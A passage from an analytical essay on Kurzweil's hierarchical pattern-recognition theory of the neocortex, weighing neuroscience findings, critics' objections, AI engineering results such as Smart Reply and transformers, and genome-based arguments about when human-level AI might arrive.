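Now suppose the E is smudged. Once the recognisers for A, P, P and L have fired, the APPLE recogniser sends a signal down to all the E recognisers, lowering their thresholds. One of them then fires in response to marks that would normally be too unclear, which gives the APPLE recogniser its full set of inputs. *The Use of Word Level Cues for Script Recognition* (Bellaby, 2000) reports that cues from the whole word influence human readers, and describes a program that combines such cues with an ordinary letter recogniser to read ambiguous handwriting.

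Kurzweil extends the hierarchy far beyond reading. In his TED talk, he placed a recogniser for his wife entering the room about five levels above APPLE, with inputs from the look of a fabric, the sound of a voice and the smell of a perfume. Ten levels above that were recognisers for irony, humour and beauty. He said the real complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath these recognisers, although they may seem more sophisticated than one for a crossbar. A recogniser's level describes its connections rather than its height in the brain, since the neocortex is only one column thick, as Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind* points out.

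The same pattern recognisers are supposed to produce thoughts when there is nothing to perceive. Each active pattern triggers others, in a sequence that has no logic in dreams but follows a purpose in directed thinking, such as solving a problem. Kurzweil describes this process in much less detail than the reading example, which has a definite input and a correct answer.

### How the hierarchy grows

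On Kurzweil's account, a newborn's neocortex contains recognisers but no learned patterns. When the input matches no stored pattern, a free recogniser stores the input as a new pattern and connects to the lower-level recognisers for its parts. A child who knows the letters can therefore learn APPLE without learning the strokes again. The recognisers connect through a grid of spare connections that formed in the embryo, so the brain doesn't have to grow a new fibre for each link.

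The supply of recognisers is limited. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that adults have filled up their neocortex and must keep forgetting things to make room. This is a problem for his learning rule, because almost every view of the world differs a little from earlier ones. If a person stored ten new patterns every second of a sixteen-hour day, 300 million recognisers would fill up in about seventeen months. The brain would need a good way to decide which differences to ignore and which patterns to give up. Kurzweil suggests that the cortex organises itself using something equivalent to linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources, but this still requires some measure of which patterns are worth keeping.

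### Hidden Markov models

Kurzweil says a hidden Markov model is the mathematically optimal way for a recogniser to calculate its probability. A Markov model moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the states and must infer them from the outputs they produce. In speech recognition, the hidden states are the sounds a speaker is making, and the outputs are measurements of short slices of audio.

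The model contains the probability of starting in each state, of moving from each state to each other state, and of each state producing each output. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the states and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs, the probability of a whole sequence is

P(states and outputs) = P(s₁) · P(o₁ given s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) · P(o₂ given s₂) × …

with another pair of terms for each further step. A speech recogniser searches for the sequence of states that makes this product largest, and that is its best guess at what the speaker said.

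Such a model can also represent size, such as the length of a vowel. Suppose one state stands for the vowel, and at each slice of audio the model has a 0.9 probability of staying in it. The vowel then lasts ten slices on average, but the most likely length is one slice, and the standard deviation is 9.5. Real vowels vary less in length. A chain of five states, each with a 0.5 probability of staying in it, also lasts ten slices on average, but its standard deviation is only 3.2. A designer can set both the expected size and its variability by choosing the number of states and their probabilities.

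In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can contain an entire lower-level model. The state for the word APPLE contains a model of its letters, and the state for the letter A contains a model of its strokes. When the model enters such a state, it runs through the lower-level model, then moves on to the next state at the level above. Shai Fine, Yoram Singer and Naftali Tishby published the formal definition in 1998.

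Du Castel (2015) explains in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind* that these models derive from stochastic grammars, sets of rules with probabilities attached. A grammar can nest a pattern inside another of the same kind to any depth, as English does with clauses, whereas the hierarchical model has a fixed number of levels. This limit is hard to reconcile with *How to Create a Mind*, where Kurzweil describes human thought as an unending recursive process and gives a six-page sentence by Gabriel García Márquez as an example. But people soon lose track of nested clauses, so a model with enough levels might still match what they can do.

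### When the word changes the letter

The numbers below are invented, but the calculation is the one such a model performs. Someone has written APPL followed by a letter whose smudged bottom stroke makes it look more like an F than an E. The second column gives the probability that each letter would produce these marks. If all three letters are equally likely beforehand, dividing each figure by their total, 0.81, gives each letter's probability without context.

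| Letter | Probability of the marks | Reading without context | Probability after APPL | Product | Reading with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.1400 | 94% |
| F | 0.60 | 74% | 0.01 | 0.0060 | 4% |
| Y | 0.01 | 1% | 0.29 | 0.0029 | 2% |

The word level supplies the probability of each letter after APPL. APPLE is the most likely word, APPLY is possible, and F is very unlikely. Multiplying each letter's probability by the probability of the marks for that letter gives products that add up to 0.1489. Dividing each product by that total gives the reading with context. Context changes the reading from a probable F to an almost certain E, although the marks on the paper are the same.

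Clear evidence can still outweigh the expectation. Suppose the writer ended with a clean F, and an F produces such marks with probability 0.9, an E with probability 0.001 and a Y never. The products are then 0.009 for F and 0.0007 for E, so the model gives F a probability of 93%.

Kurzweil's lowered threshold has much the same effect as this multiplication. If the letter must be E or F and there is no context, E is the better guess when the marks fit it better than they fit F. After APPL, E is 70 times as likely as F before the marks are considered, so E is the better guess unless the marks fit F more than 70 times better.

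The calculation also shows a problem with sending signals both ways. The 94% for E already includes the word-level expectation. If the E recogniser sends that figure up and the APPLE recogniser treats it as independent evidence, it counts the expectation twice, and the probability of APPLE rises to 99% without any new information. Repeating the exchange would bring the probability closer and closer to 100%.

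George and Hawkins avoid double counting evidence by proposing that the cortex has two sets of cells, one that carries evidence upwards without any feedback and another that combines evidence with expectation. They say that no experimental data yet support or refute this prediction. In Kurzweil's summary, a downward signal makes a recogniser more likely to fire its ordinary output, and he does not mention any correction for double counting.

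### Where Kurzweil's confidence came from

Kurzweil had believed for decades that the brain works by recognising patterns. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* reports that he wrote a paper proposing this idea when he was 14. He then spent much of his career building machines that recognised printed characters and speech. He says the mathematics of the neocortex is very similar to hierarchical hidden Markov models, which he says he helped pioneer, in a question-and-answer section of *About The Author* on the book's website, How to Create Mind.

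Kurzweil's speech systems of the 1980s and 1990s learned from many thousands of hours of recordings. He tuned their parameters with genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. A genetic algorithm tests many versions of a system, each with different settings. It keeps the best, combines their settings, makes a few random changes and tests the new generation. After many rounds, it can find settings that nobody would have chosen by hand. He compares this process to the biological evolution that shaped the brain.

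Kurzweil concludes from the success of such systems that there must be "an essential mathematical equivalence" between the biology and the software, or the software would not work so well. This doesn't follow, because two very different methods can solve the same problem. In aviation, Kurzweil's own favourite comparison, engineers achieved flight without copying how birds flap. Marcus says Kurzweil did the reverse of what he promised, and reverse-engineered his companies' computer systems to get a theory of the mind. That is a little unfair about the general idea, which Kurzweil had before he had any companies, but it reasonably describes where the mathematics came from.

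The speech systems are also weak evidence that a hierarchy of recognisers can organise itself, which is the part of the theory that matters most to Kurzweil's forecast. He acknowledges that most hierarchical hidden Markov models have fairly fixed connections and that AI had not matched the brain's ability to build its own hierarchy. The systems showed that a hierarchy can recognise speech once engineers have designed it, but not that 300 million recognisers would organise themselves into one that could understand irony.

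### Three claims in one theory

The theory combines three claims that could be true or false separately: the cortex is hierarchical, the cortex is uniform, and pattern recognition is enough for thought.

Hubel and Wiesel's work suggests that the visual cortex is hierarchical, with some cells building on the outputs of others. It doesn't show whether the areas that handle language or planning use the same method. The parts of a hierarchy can work in very different ways, as a car's engine and brakes do.

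Uniformity would save engineers the most work. It also implies that people differ from other mammals mainly in having more neocortex. Kurzweil accepts this, and credits the larger human forehead, which made room for more neocortex, with the invention of language, art and science. Marcus objects that rodents presumably recognise patterns hierarchically too, and that the theory does not explain why they don't talk. To answer him, Kurzweil would have to show that enough of the same recognisers can produce language.

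A uniform circuit need not be a pattern recogniser, however. Engineers can build an entire computer from one type of logic gate, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Knowing the gate type reveals almost nothing about the programs the computer runs, because those depend on how the gates connect and what is in memory. Kurzweil would reply that learning sets the connections in the brain, but then a copy of the cortex needs the right learning rule at least as much as the right circuit. According to a critical review of his book, republished by Berfrois, Kurzweil gets from uniformity to a general theory of mind by taking pattern recognition to be the essence of mind and having one mechanism carry out all of it.

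The claim that pattern recognition is enough for thought is the most ambitious of the three. *How to Create a Mind* says that one mechanism for recognising, remembering and predicting patterns "accounts for the great diversity of our thinking". But du Castel notes that Kurzweil's plan for an artificial mind adds one module to check for contradictions and another to look for new ideas through metaphors. Kurzweil could say that the first module improves on the brain, since he thinks people are poor at noticing their own contradictions. But people do notice some, and the theory should explain how they do this with recognisers alone. Kurzweil also says that basic drives and motivations come from older parts of the brain, so a copy of the neocortex would still need goals from somewhere else.

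Marcus complains that almost anything an animal does could count as hierarchical pattern recognition. If the term covers planning, imagining and wanting as well as reading letters, the theory is hard to refute but gives engineers little guidance on building a machine that does those things.

Engineers can get their software by copying this one mechanism, as Kurzweil forecasts, only if all three claims are true. If the cortex is hierarchical but not uniform, they would have to decode hundreds of specialised regions, the task he described in 2001. If it is uniform but pattern recognition is not enough, they could copy the mechanism perfectly and still have to discover what else thinking requires.

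## What brains and working AI systems say about the hierarchical theory

Neuroscientists had mapped a hierarchy in the visual cortex two decades before Kurzweil published his theory. Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, pooled many studies of the macaque brain and counted 305 connections among 32 visual areas. The cortex has six layers of cells, and the layer where a connection ends indicates its direction. Connections leading away from the eye mostly end in layer 4, while those leading back mostly end in other layers. This rule sorts the areas into ten levels, with the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the bottom. Most pairs of connected areas have connections both ways, which Kurzweil's theory requires because its signals travel both up and down the hierarchy.

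### How firm the hierarchy is

*Anatomy of hierarchy* describes a later analysis of the same data that confirmed a strong hierarchical order but found 150,000 versions of the map that fit equally well. Felleman himself later wrote, with Jay Hegdé, that the levels are clear-cut only as far as two intermediate areas, V4 and MT. According to *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?*, they added that a hierarchy of wiring does not imply a hierarchy of processing.

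Visual areas in the mouse cortex show a similar order. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* estimates a level for each area and finds that the difference between two areas' levels predicts the layers in which their connections end, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers chose the levels to fit those same connections, so some agreement was guaranteed, but a random arrangement would be unlikely to fit so closely.

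To find out whether brain areas build on one another's results, neuroscientists have compared them with artificial neural networks, whose layers are known to work this way. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed monkeys thousands of pictures while recording from V4 and a higher area, the inferior temporal cortex. They ran the same pictures through a network they had optimised to name objects, without using any brain data. The network's top layer best predicted activity in the higher area, accounting for about half of the variation that was not noise, and a middle layer best predicted activity in V4.

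*Brain-AI convergence*, a review from June 2026, describes how such a hierarchy could arise through unsupervised learning. A network that learns to represent images with few active units develops edge detectors like those in V1, and a deeper version develops units for abstract features such as faces. This helps Kurzweil's theory, which requires the hierarchy to organise itself.

Predicting an area's activity is a loose test, however, because two systems can vary together for reasons unrelated to the task. In 2022 Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tried a stricter one. They translated recorded brain activity into the format of a network layer, substituted it for that layer's own activity, and checked whether the network still named the object. Activity from every visual area they tested worked best in the late layers, even activity from V1, which should have worked best in an early layer if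 V1 works like one. The timing suggested that information about the object travels back down from higher areas to lower ones. This fits Kurzweil's claim that expectations flow downwards, but not a simple progression from edges to objects.

Language provides the closest match between the layers of an AI model and the timing of brain activity. In a study published in 2025, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a 30-minute story, and ran the same words through the language model GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The deeper the layer, the later the brain activity it predicted best. In Broca's area, a region important for language, the correlation between a layer's depth and this delay was about 0.85. The brain seems to interpret a word in roughly the same order of steps as the model. But these delays occurred within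 one area, so they may come from a single circuit repeatedly processing its own output rather than from signals passing up through a hierarchy of recognisers.

### Shallow brains and a thousand brains

Kurzweil's theory is almost entirely about the cortex. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, point out that cortical areas at every level also exchange signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. For example, V1, the parietal cortex and the frontal eye field each send output straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps steer the eyes, whereas on the standard view a signal that moves the eyes climbs through the three areas in that order. Several areas at different levels also respond almost simultaneously to a brief image, which is hard to explain if each needs input from the one below.

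Suzuki and colleagues describe the cortex as essentially one giant layer of modules working in parallel, a view they call the shallow brain hypothesis. They accept that the cortex also uses hierarchical inference, but doubt that most of its processing is hierarchical.

In *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026) built a working model of the idea. The model receives an image of two squares and has to look towards the brighter one or away from it, depending on a cue. A short subcortical path favours the brighter square. A deeper network, modelled on the cortex, processes the cue and can switch off the short path. The model took 189 milliseconds on average to look towards the brighter square and 241 to look away, compared with 179 and 231 for monkeys. A mixed design can therefore reproduce the behaviour, but Lee and colleagues wired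 in the short path and its off switch by hand. They also say nobody had yet proved the hypothesis.

Jeff Hawkins's recent work is a more awkward problem for Kurzweil, because Kurzweil's theory closely resembles Hawkins's earlier model. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) now call the cortex a heterarchy, meaning that it has hierarchical connections but also many that don't follow the hierarchy. V1, the primary visual area, and V2, the next one up, both receive input from the eye through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. As far as anyone knows, every column of cortex also sends output to motor centres. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch connect directly with one another in both directions. These connections would make little sense if the areas detected only simple features, because seeing an edge reveals little about what the hand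 is feeling.

They explain this by proposing that every column learns whole objects. A column combines sensations with information about movement and stores which feature lies at which location, much as someone can learn the shape of a mug by running a fingertip over it. Columns that sense different parts of the same object compare results to identify it. Hierarchical connections have the narrower role of representing objects made of other objects, such as a bicycle with its wheels. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, an AI system based on this design, in which a low-level module can connect directly to one that represents far more complex things.

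Kurzweil's lowest recognisers detect strokes, and all his recognisers store patterns as one-dimensional lists. In the Thousand Brains theory of Hawkins and colleagues, each cortical column learns a three-dimensional model of an object as its sensor moves. Hawkins and colleagues still agree with Mountcastle that one circuit repeats across the cortex. If they are right, Kurzweil was right about uniformity but wrong about what the circuit does, and engineers who copied his recogniser would be copying the wrong design. Their theory is far from established, though. It requires cortical cells that track a sensor's location on an object, much as grid cells track an animal's position in its surroundings, and experiments have not yet settled whether every column has them.

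### Is the cortex uniform?

Kurzweil uses the uniformity of the cortex to explain why one part can take over another's job, according to Colin McGinn's review of *How to Create a Mind*, excerpted in Berfrois. Evidence for this comes from ferrets in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT redirected signals from the eye to the auditory cortex soon after birth. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in V1 do. In 2000 the team reported that the ferrets responded to lights that only the rewired pathway could detect as if they saw them rather than heard them. The auditory cortex can evidently learn to process images, but its map of angles was less orderly than the one in a normal V1, which suggests that the areas differ somewhat from the start.

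The case for columns is weaker. In *The Cortical Column: A Structure without a Function* (2005), Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argue that half a century of research had failed to show what columns are for. Many monkeys have alternating bands of V1 cells that favour the left or right eye. Some squirrel monkeys have clear bands and others hardly any, with no obvious difference in their vision. Kurzweil could give up columns without changing much of his theory, because his recognisers have no fixed boundaries. But he would need a new way to count recognisers, since his total starts from the number of columns.

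Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean doubt that similar-looking circuits all do the same thing. In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), they suggest that the cortex performs many elementary operations, such as holding an item in memory, routing information and producing a sequence. They compare the cortex to a chip made of identical blocks that engineers can configure for different functions. The ferret experiment is compatible with this, because vision and hearing may need similar operations. It would be much more surprising if the auditory cortex could take over planning.

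The MICrONS project's wiring map, published in 2025, contains evidence for both sides. Its scientists recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then used electron microscope images to reconstruct the wiring of the same tissue, which has about 500 million connections. Neurons that responded to similar things tended to connect with each other, both within an area and between areas, and a uniform cortex would need general rules of this kind. However, inhibitory cells connected to particular types of cell in very specific ways, so the circuit is more intricate than Kurzweil's description of a recogniser. The map also covers only visual areas in one mouse. To test uniformity properly, researchers would need to compare it with an equally detailed map of an area that handles planning or, in people, language.

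### Is pattern recognition enough for thought?

In *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, Marcus complains that Kurzweil never tested his theory. He expected Kurzweil, as a computer scientist, to write a program based on the theory and compare its predictions with human behaviour. Kurzweil instead offered a lot of neuroanatomy and nine pages of thought experiments that cite no psychologists. The criticism still holds. Kurzweil's theory predicts that people will struggle to recite the alphabet backwards, but so does any theory in which memories have an order.

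Marcus's argument from engineering has held up less well. He noted that Google's largest pattern recogniser, running on 16,000 processor cores, had learned to detect cats from ten million YouTube videos but scored only 15.8% on sorting images into 20,000 categories. He concluded that such systems "still stink" and could not come close to understanding natural language. However, random guessing would have scored 0.005%, and a month before his review appeared, the deep network AlexNet had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language models now answer questions, write programs and complete tasks that take people hours.

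Marcus had a stronger case with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because Watson combined statistical learning with methods based on symbolic logic. Today's AI agents also combine a trained network with other tools, such as search engines and programming tools. Kurzweil drew a similar lesson from Watson in his book and recommended combining hand-coded knowledge with automated learning. That is sensible engineering advice, but it fits poorly with the claim that a single mechanism accounts for thought.

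McGinn objects that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out most of the mind, including emotion, imagination, reasoning and intention. Kurzweil answers that memory and thought reuse the patterns that perception stored. This could explain how someone pictures an absent friend, but it is much less clear how it explains deciding whether to call them.

McGinn's best-known charge is that Kurzweil relies on homunculi, imaginary little people inside the head. In a passage reproduced in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (2013), he denies that neurons literally signal to each other. He holds that only people process information, and that neurons make this possible. On this view, if Kurzweil says that a group of neurons recognises a letter, he explains one act of recognition by assuming another. The neuroscientist Joe Herbert answered in The New York Review of Books in May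 2013 that assemblies of neurons do read and understand. He added that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight, and McGinn replied that it is birds that fly, not their wings.

Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013) makes the same accusation, calling Kurzweil "a professor of transferred epithets" because he uses words such as "recognising" and "predicting" interchangeably for people, brains and computers.

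The charge would defeat the theory only if some recogniser needed the abilities of a whole person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1970s that an explanation can use homunculi as long as each is simpler than what it helps to explain, down to ones so simple that a machine could do their job. Kurzweil's account of reading meets this condition. His recognisers combine weighted inputs and fire above a threshold, so the APPLE example would still work without the word "recognise". He gives no comparable account of which inputs would make a recogniser for irony fire, so at that level he is using the word "recogniser" in place of an explanation.

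Much of the remaining dispute is about consciousness. Kurzweil believes that machines that talk convincingly about their experiences will be conscious persons. Prospect calls this absurd, since a machine might just fool people. The forecast of human-level AI does not depend on who is right, because it is about what machines can do.

### What engineers built

Hawkins's company, Numenta, spent years developing Hierarchical Temporal Memory. The method's main practical use was detecting unusual readings in data streams, such as those from computer servers. It never seriously competed with deep networks at recognising images or speech.

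Dileep George, who had worked on that system with Hawkins, later co-founded Vicarious. The company's recursive cortical network is probably the closest anyone has come to building Kurzweil's reading example. It represents a letter as a hierarchy of contours and uses signals from higher levels to decide which marks belong to which letter. In 2017 George and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that the network could solve about two-thirds of a common type of CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites displayed to block automated programs. The network had trained on only a few clean examples of each character, whereas a leading deep network needed a training set about 50,000 times larger.

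This is the best evidence that Kurzweil's general approach has advantages. But the designers built in assumptions about contours and surfaces that suit letters and simple objects, and nobody scaled the system up to general images or language.

Deep networks succeeded with fewer built-in assumptions and far more data. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce it. This method is called backpropagation. Kurzweil's recognisers have no equivalent method, because a free recogniser stores a new pattern instead.

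Even speech recognition, where Kurzweil had used hidden Markov models successfully, moved to deep networks during the 2010s. One weakness of hidden Markov models is that they carry information forward only in their current state. A model with N states can carry log₂ N bits, so carrying 100 bits about the start of a sentence takes 2^100 states, or about 10^30, whereas a neural network can do it with 100 on/off units.

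Arranging the states in a hierarchy helps only partly. Suppose a lower-level model processes the subject of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". When it finishes, the level above retains only that a subject has occurred. To choose between "is" and "are", the upper level needs separate states for singular and plural subjects. It also needs more states for every other detail that might matter later, such as whether the subject is a person.

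The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, avoids this problem and now underlies nearly all large language models. For each word, it calculates how relevant every earlier word is and combines information from the relevant ones, a step called attention. When it predicts the word after "cabinet", it can therefore draw directly on "keys". GPT-3 has 96 such layers.

| | Kurzweil's theory | Recursive cortical network | Transformer |
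|---|---|---|---|
| Layers build on one another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same basic design throughout | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| How distant parts of the input interact | Through higher levels | Through higher levels and links between neighbours | Directly |
| Signals return to lower levels during recognition | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it learns | Stores new patterns | Stores new patterns | Reduces errors in all layers together |

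Transformers also support Kurzweil's idea that a uniform design can handle different senses, at least as an engineering principle. Much the same stack of layers can process text, images or sound once a program has converted the input into lists of numbers. This does not show whether the cortex is also uniform.

### Kurzweil's own system at Google

Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012, which gave him the chance to try his ideas with a large company's data and computers. His team rebuilt Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails. The original system, described in *Smart Reply* (2016), used a recurrent neural network, which processes an email one word at a time. It already helped write 10% of replies on the mobile version of Google's Inbox app.

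Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, cite Kurzweil's theory as a reason for using a hierarchy of similar modules. Their system adds up numerical representations of the short word sequences in an email, then uses a neural network to turn the total into a list of numbers. It does the same for each reply in a fixed set and suggests the replies whose numbers best match the email's. Strope and Kurzweil (2017), in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, describe two levels of hierarchy. The lower level makes separate predictions from features such as the email's body and subject line, and the upper level combines them.

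The team compared successive versions with the original system by how often users clicked on a suggestion and how long the system took to respond.

| Change | Clicks, relative to original | Response time, relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Quick scoring, then careful scoring of the best candidates | 67% | 10% |
| Favour common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Better sampling of training data and two-level structure | 104% | 10% |
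| Improve the quick scoring and drop the careful step | 104% | 2% |
| Faster search | 104% | 1% |

Users clicked slightly more often, and the system responded a hundred times faster. This was a clear engineering success but weak evidence for the theory. The team introduced the two-level structure together with better-chosen data, so the results do not show how much the hierarchy contributed. Favouring common replies produced a bigger gain.

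The system also matches the theory only loosely. It has two levels, whereas Kurzweil places recognisers for irony some fifteen levels above those for words. It sends no expectations from the upper level to the lower, and it can't compose a new reply. In his 2012 book, Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks and preferred hidden Markov models, genetic algorithms and vector quantization, which replaces many similar values with one representative. Smart Reply is built from neural networks and uses only one of his three preferred methods, vector quantization, to speed up the search.

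Henderson and colleagues argued that their network did not need to directly encode relationships between distant words, because the hierarchy would handle them. A month later, other researchers at Google published the transformer, which handles those relationships directly.

### Did deep learning vindicate the theory?

Kurzweil can reasonably claim some credit. In a 2013 interview excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he would call deep learning "hierarchical learning". He had bet that machines could learn increasingly abstract patterns from data with one general method, while Marcus was arguing that no such method would work on its own. Kurzweil's position looks much better now than it did in 2012.

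The broad idea of hierarchical processing is much older than Kurzweil's book, as Fukushima's neocognitron shows, and Suzuki and colleagues trace the layered design of deep networks to findings about the visual cortex. Kurzweil added ordered lists and stored sizes for each input, and he relied on hidden Markov models and downward signals. Deep networks and transformers succeeded largely without these features, and the systems closest to his design did not scale.

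The evidence suggests that engineers succeeded with the broad idea of hierarchy but without Kurzweil's specific design. A defender could dismiss these features as details, but the theory would then be so general that almost any successful network with several layers would confirm it.

Either way, the brain theory no longer plays its intended role in the forecast. If layered networks do vindicate the theory, engineers have had the essential method for about a decade, without the brain scans Kurzweil expected to need. The date then depends on how soon developers can supply enough computing power and data, and human-level AI could easily arrive before 2029.

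If the networks succeeded independently of the theory, the theory's flaws are no reason to expect human-level AI later. But the brain is then weaker evidence that the networks will reach human level at all, because it proves only that the brain's own method can. The networks might still lack something that people have, such as the ability to learn from a few examples. Engineers might have to go back to neuroscience to find it, and no growth curve for computing power would show when they will succeed.

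## Whether the missing software is small and improving fast

Kurzweil can't predict a date for human-level AI from fast hardware alone, so he also has to show that the software will be ready on time. Besides relying on his theory of the neocortex, he argues that the brain's design is small enough for engineers to work out, and that brain scanning and software are improving exponentially, as hardware is.

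### How much information the genome holds

Kurzweil's evidence for a small design is the size of the human genome. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the calculation as Kurzweil gave it in 2010:

- The genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million.
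- Removing repetition and compressing the rest leaves about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that describes the brain, which makes 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, this is a million lines of code.

In 2001 Kurzweil had put the brain's initial design at 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word.

The compression step is the weakest. Lossless compression programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth, because most of the repeated stretches have picked up small differences over time. But much of the genome probably does nothing important. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8% of it, which would be 60 million of its 750 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure is therefore reasonable as an estimate of the part that matters, although he described it as the compressed size of the whole genome.

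### Myers's objection

Myers objected that the brain's design is not in the genome at all. The genome holds a set of molecular tools, with rules for switching them on and off in response to a cell's surroundings. A brain forms as billions of cells signal to one another, and anyone deriving it from the genome would have to simulate that whole process. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that helps control cell growth. Biologists could not infer its function from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others.

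Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. He said the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, accepted the repetition but said that each neuron differs from its neighbours in important ways that the genome does not specify. He also denied that the size of a seed limits the complexity of what grows from it. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple.

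Kurzweil is right on the narrow point that a process following fixed rules adds no information in the technical sense, because anyone who has the starting state and the rules can reproduce the result. For example, a short program can print a million digits of pi, which look random but contain no information beyond what is already in the program. Only chance and the outside world can add more. Myers's computer games come from outside the chip, so they correspond to what a brain learns, which Kurzweil never claimed the genome contains. He estimated in 2001 that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

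The brain's design is harder to separate from its experience than this suggests. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objects that no brain exists "prior to its interaction with the environment", since the two develop together. Kurzweil could reply that his machines would also learn from their surroundings.

Myers has the stronger argument about the million lines of code. The genome can be short because the cell already has the machinery to read it and the laws of chemistry carry out its instructions. A programmer would have to supply substitutes for both or find a different description of the finished design, and either could be longer than the genome.

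### A small design can still be hard to find

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because the brain has roughly 10^11, or 2^37, neurons. Listing all 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

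Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in 2024. Their "genome" was a small network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The small network had far fewer parameters than the larger one, sometimes hundreds of times fewer. Yet the larger network could use these connections to perform nearly as well as a fully trained one, without any training of its own. A compact set of rules can evidently specify a capable network, as Kurzweil's argument requires.

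But the researchers had to find those rules by training, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the ones in the genome. Zador himself concluded that much of what animals do is innate, and that evolution has therefore already produced much of what AI developers try to produce through learning.

The size of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A modern encryption key may be only 16 bytes long, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Engineers who study the brain aren't guessing blindly, and they can build on partial success, which someone guessing keys can't do. Still, we can't tell from Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes whether the search will take ten years or two hundred.

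A programmer can write a basic GPT-type language model, including its training code, in about 600 lines, using standard software libraries for the arithmetic. The trained GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which occupy about 350 billion bytes. Kurzweil was right that a small design could produce something enormous by learning. But researchers took almost sixty years to get from the first trainable neural networks, in the late 1950s, to the transformer.

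### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. They thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. In their view, each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining, an effect they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".

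This is nearly the reverse of the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier. Allen and Greaves also doubted that a detailed scan would help much without a theory. They pointed out that to simulate a bird's flight, one would need not only a complete diagram of its anatomy but also knowledge of how the parts work together. The comparison drew attention at the time, including in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

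In a 2006 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disputed Kurzweil's case for the success of AI. Faster processors and sharper scanners show that researchers have better tools, but not how close they are to a theory of thought, or even that they are approaching one.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title they had adapted. He repeated the genome argument to counter their statement that evolution had individually refined every neural circuit. Zador's arithmetic supports him here, since the genome is too small to encode so many separate designs. But it does not show how long the shared design will take to understand, which was the main point in dispute.

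According to Innovation Toronto, Kurzweil's 2012 book says experts such as Allen disagreed with him out of "scientist's pessimism", because researchers struggling with the next problem cannot imagine the technology ten generations later. His favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. Critics expected it to take thousands of years at the speed of the first machines, but it finished within its fifteen-year schedule. However, the project succeeded at reading the sequence, a repetitive measurement that faster machines could speed up, and biologists are still working out what much of the sequence does.

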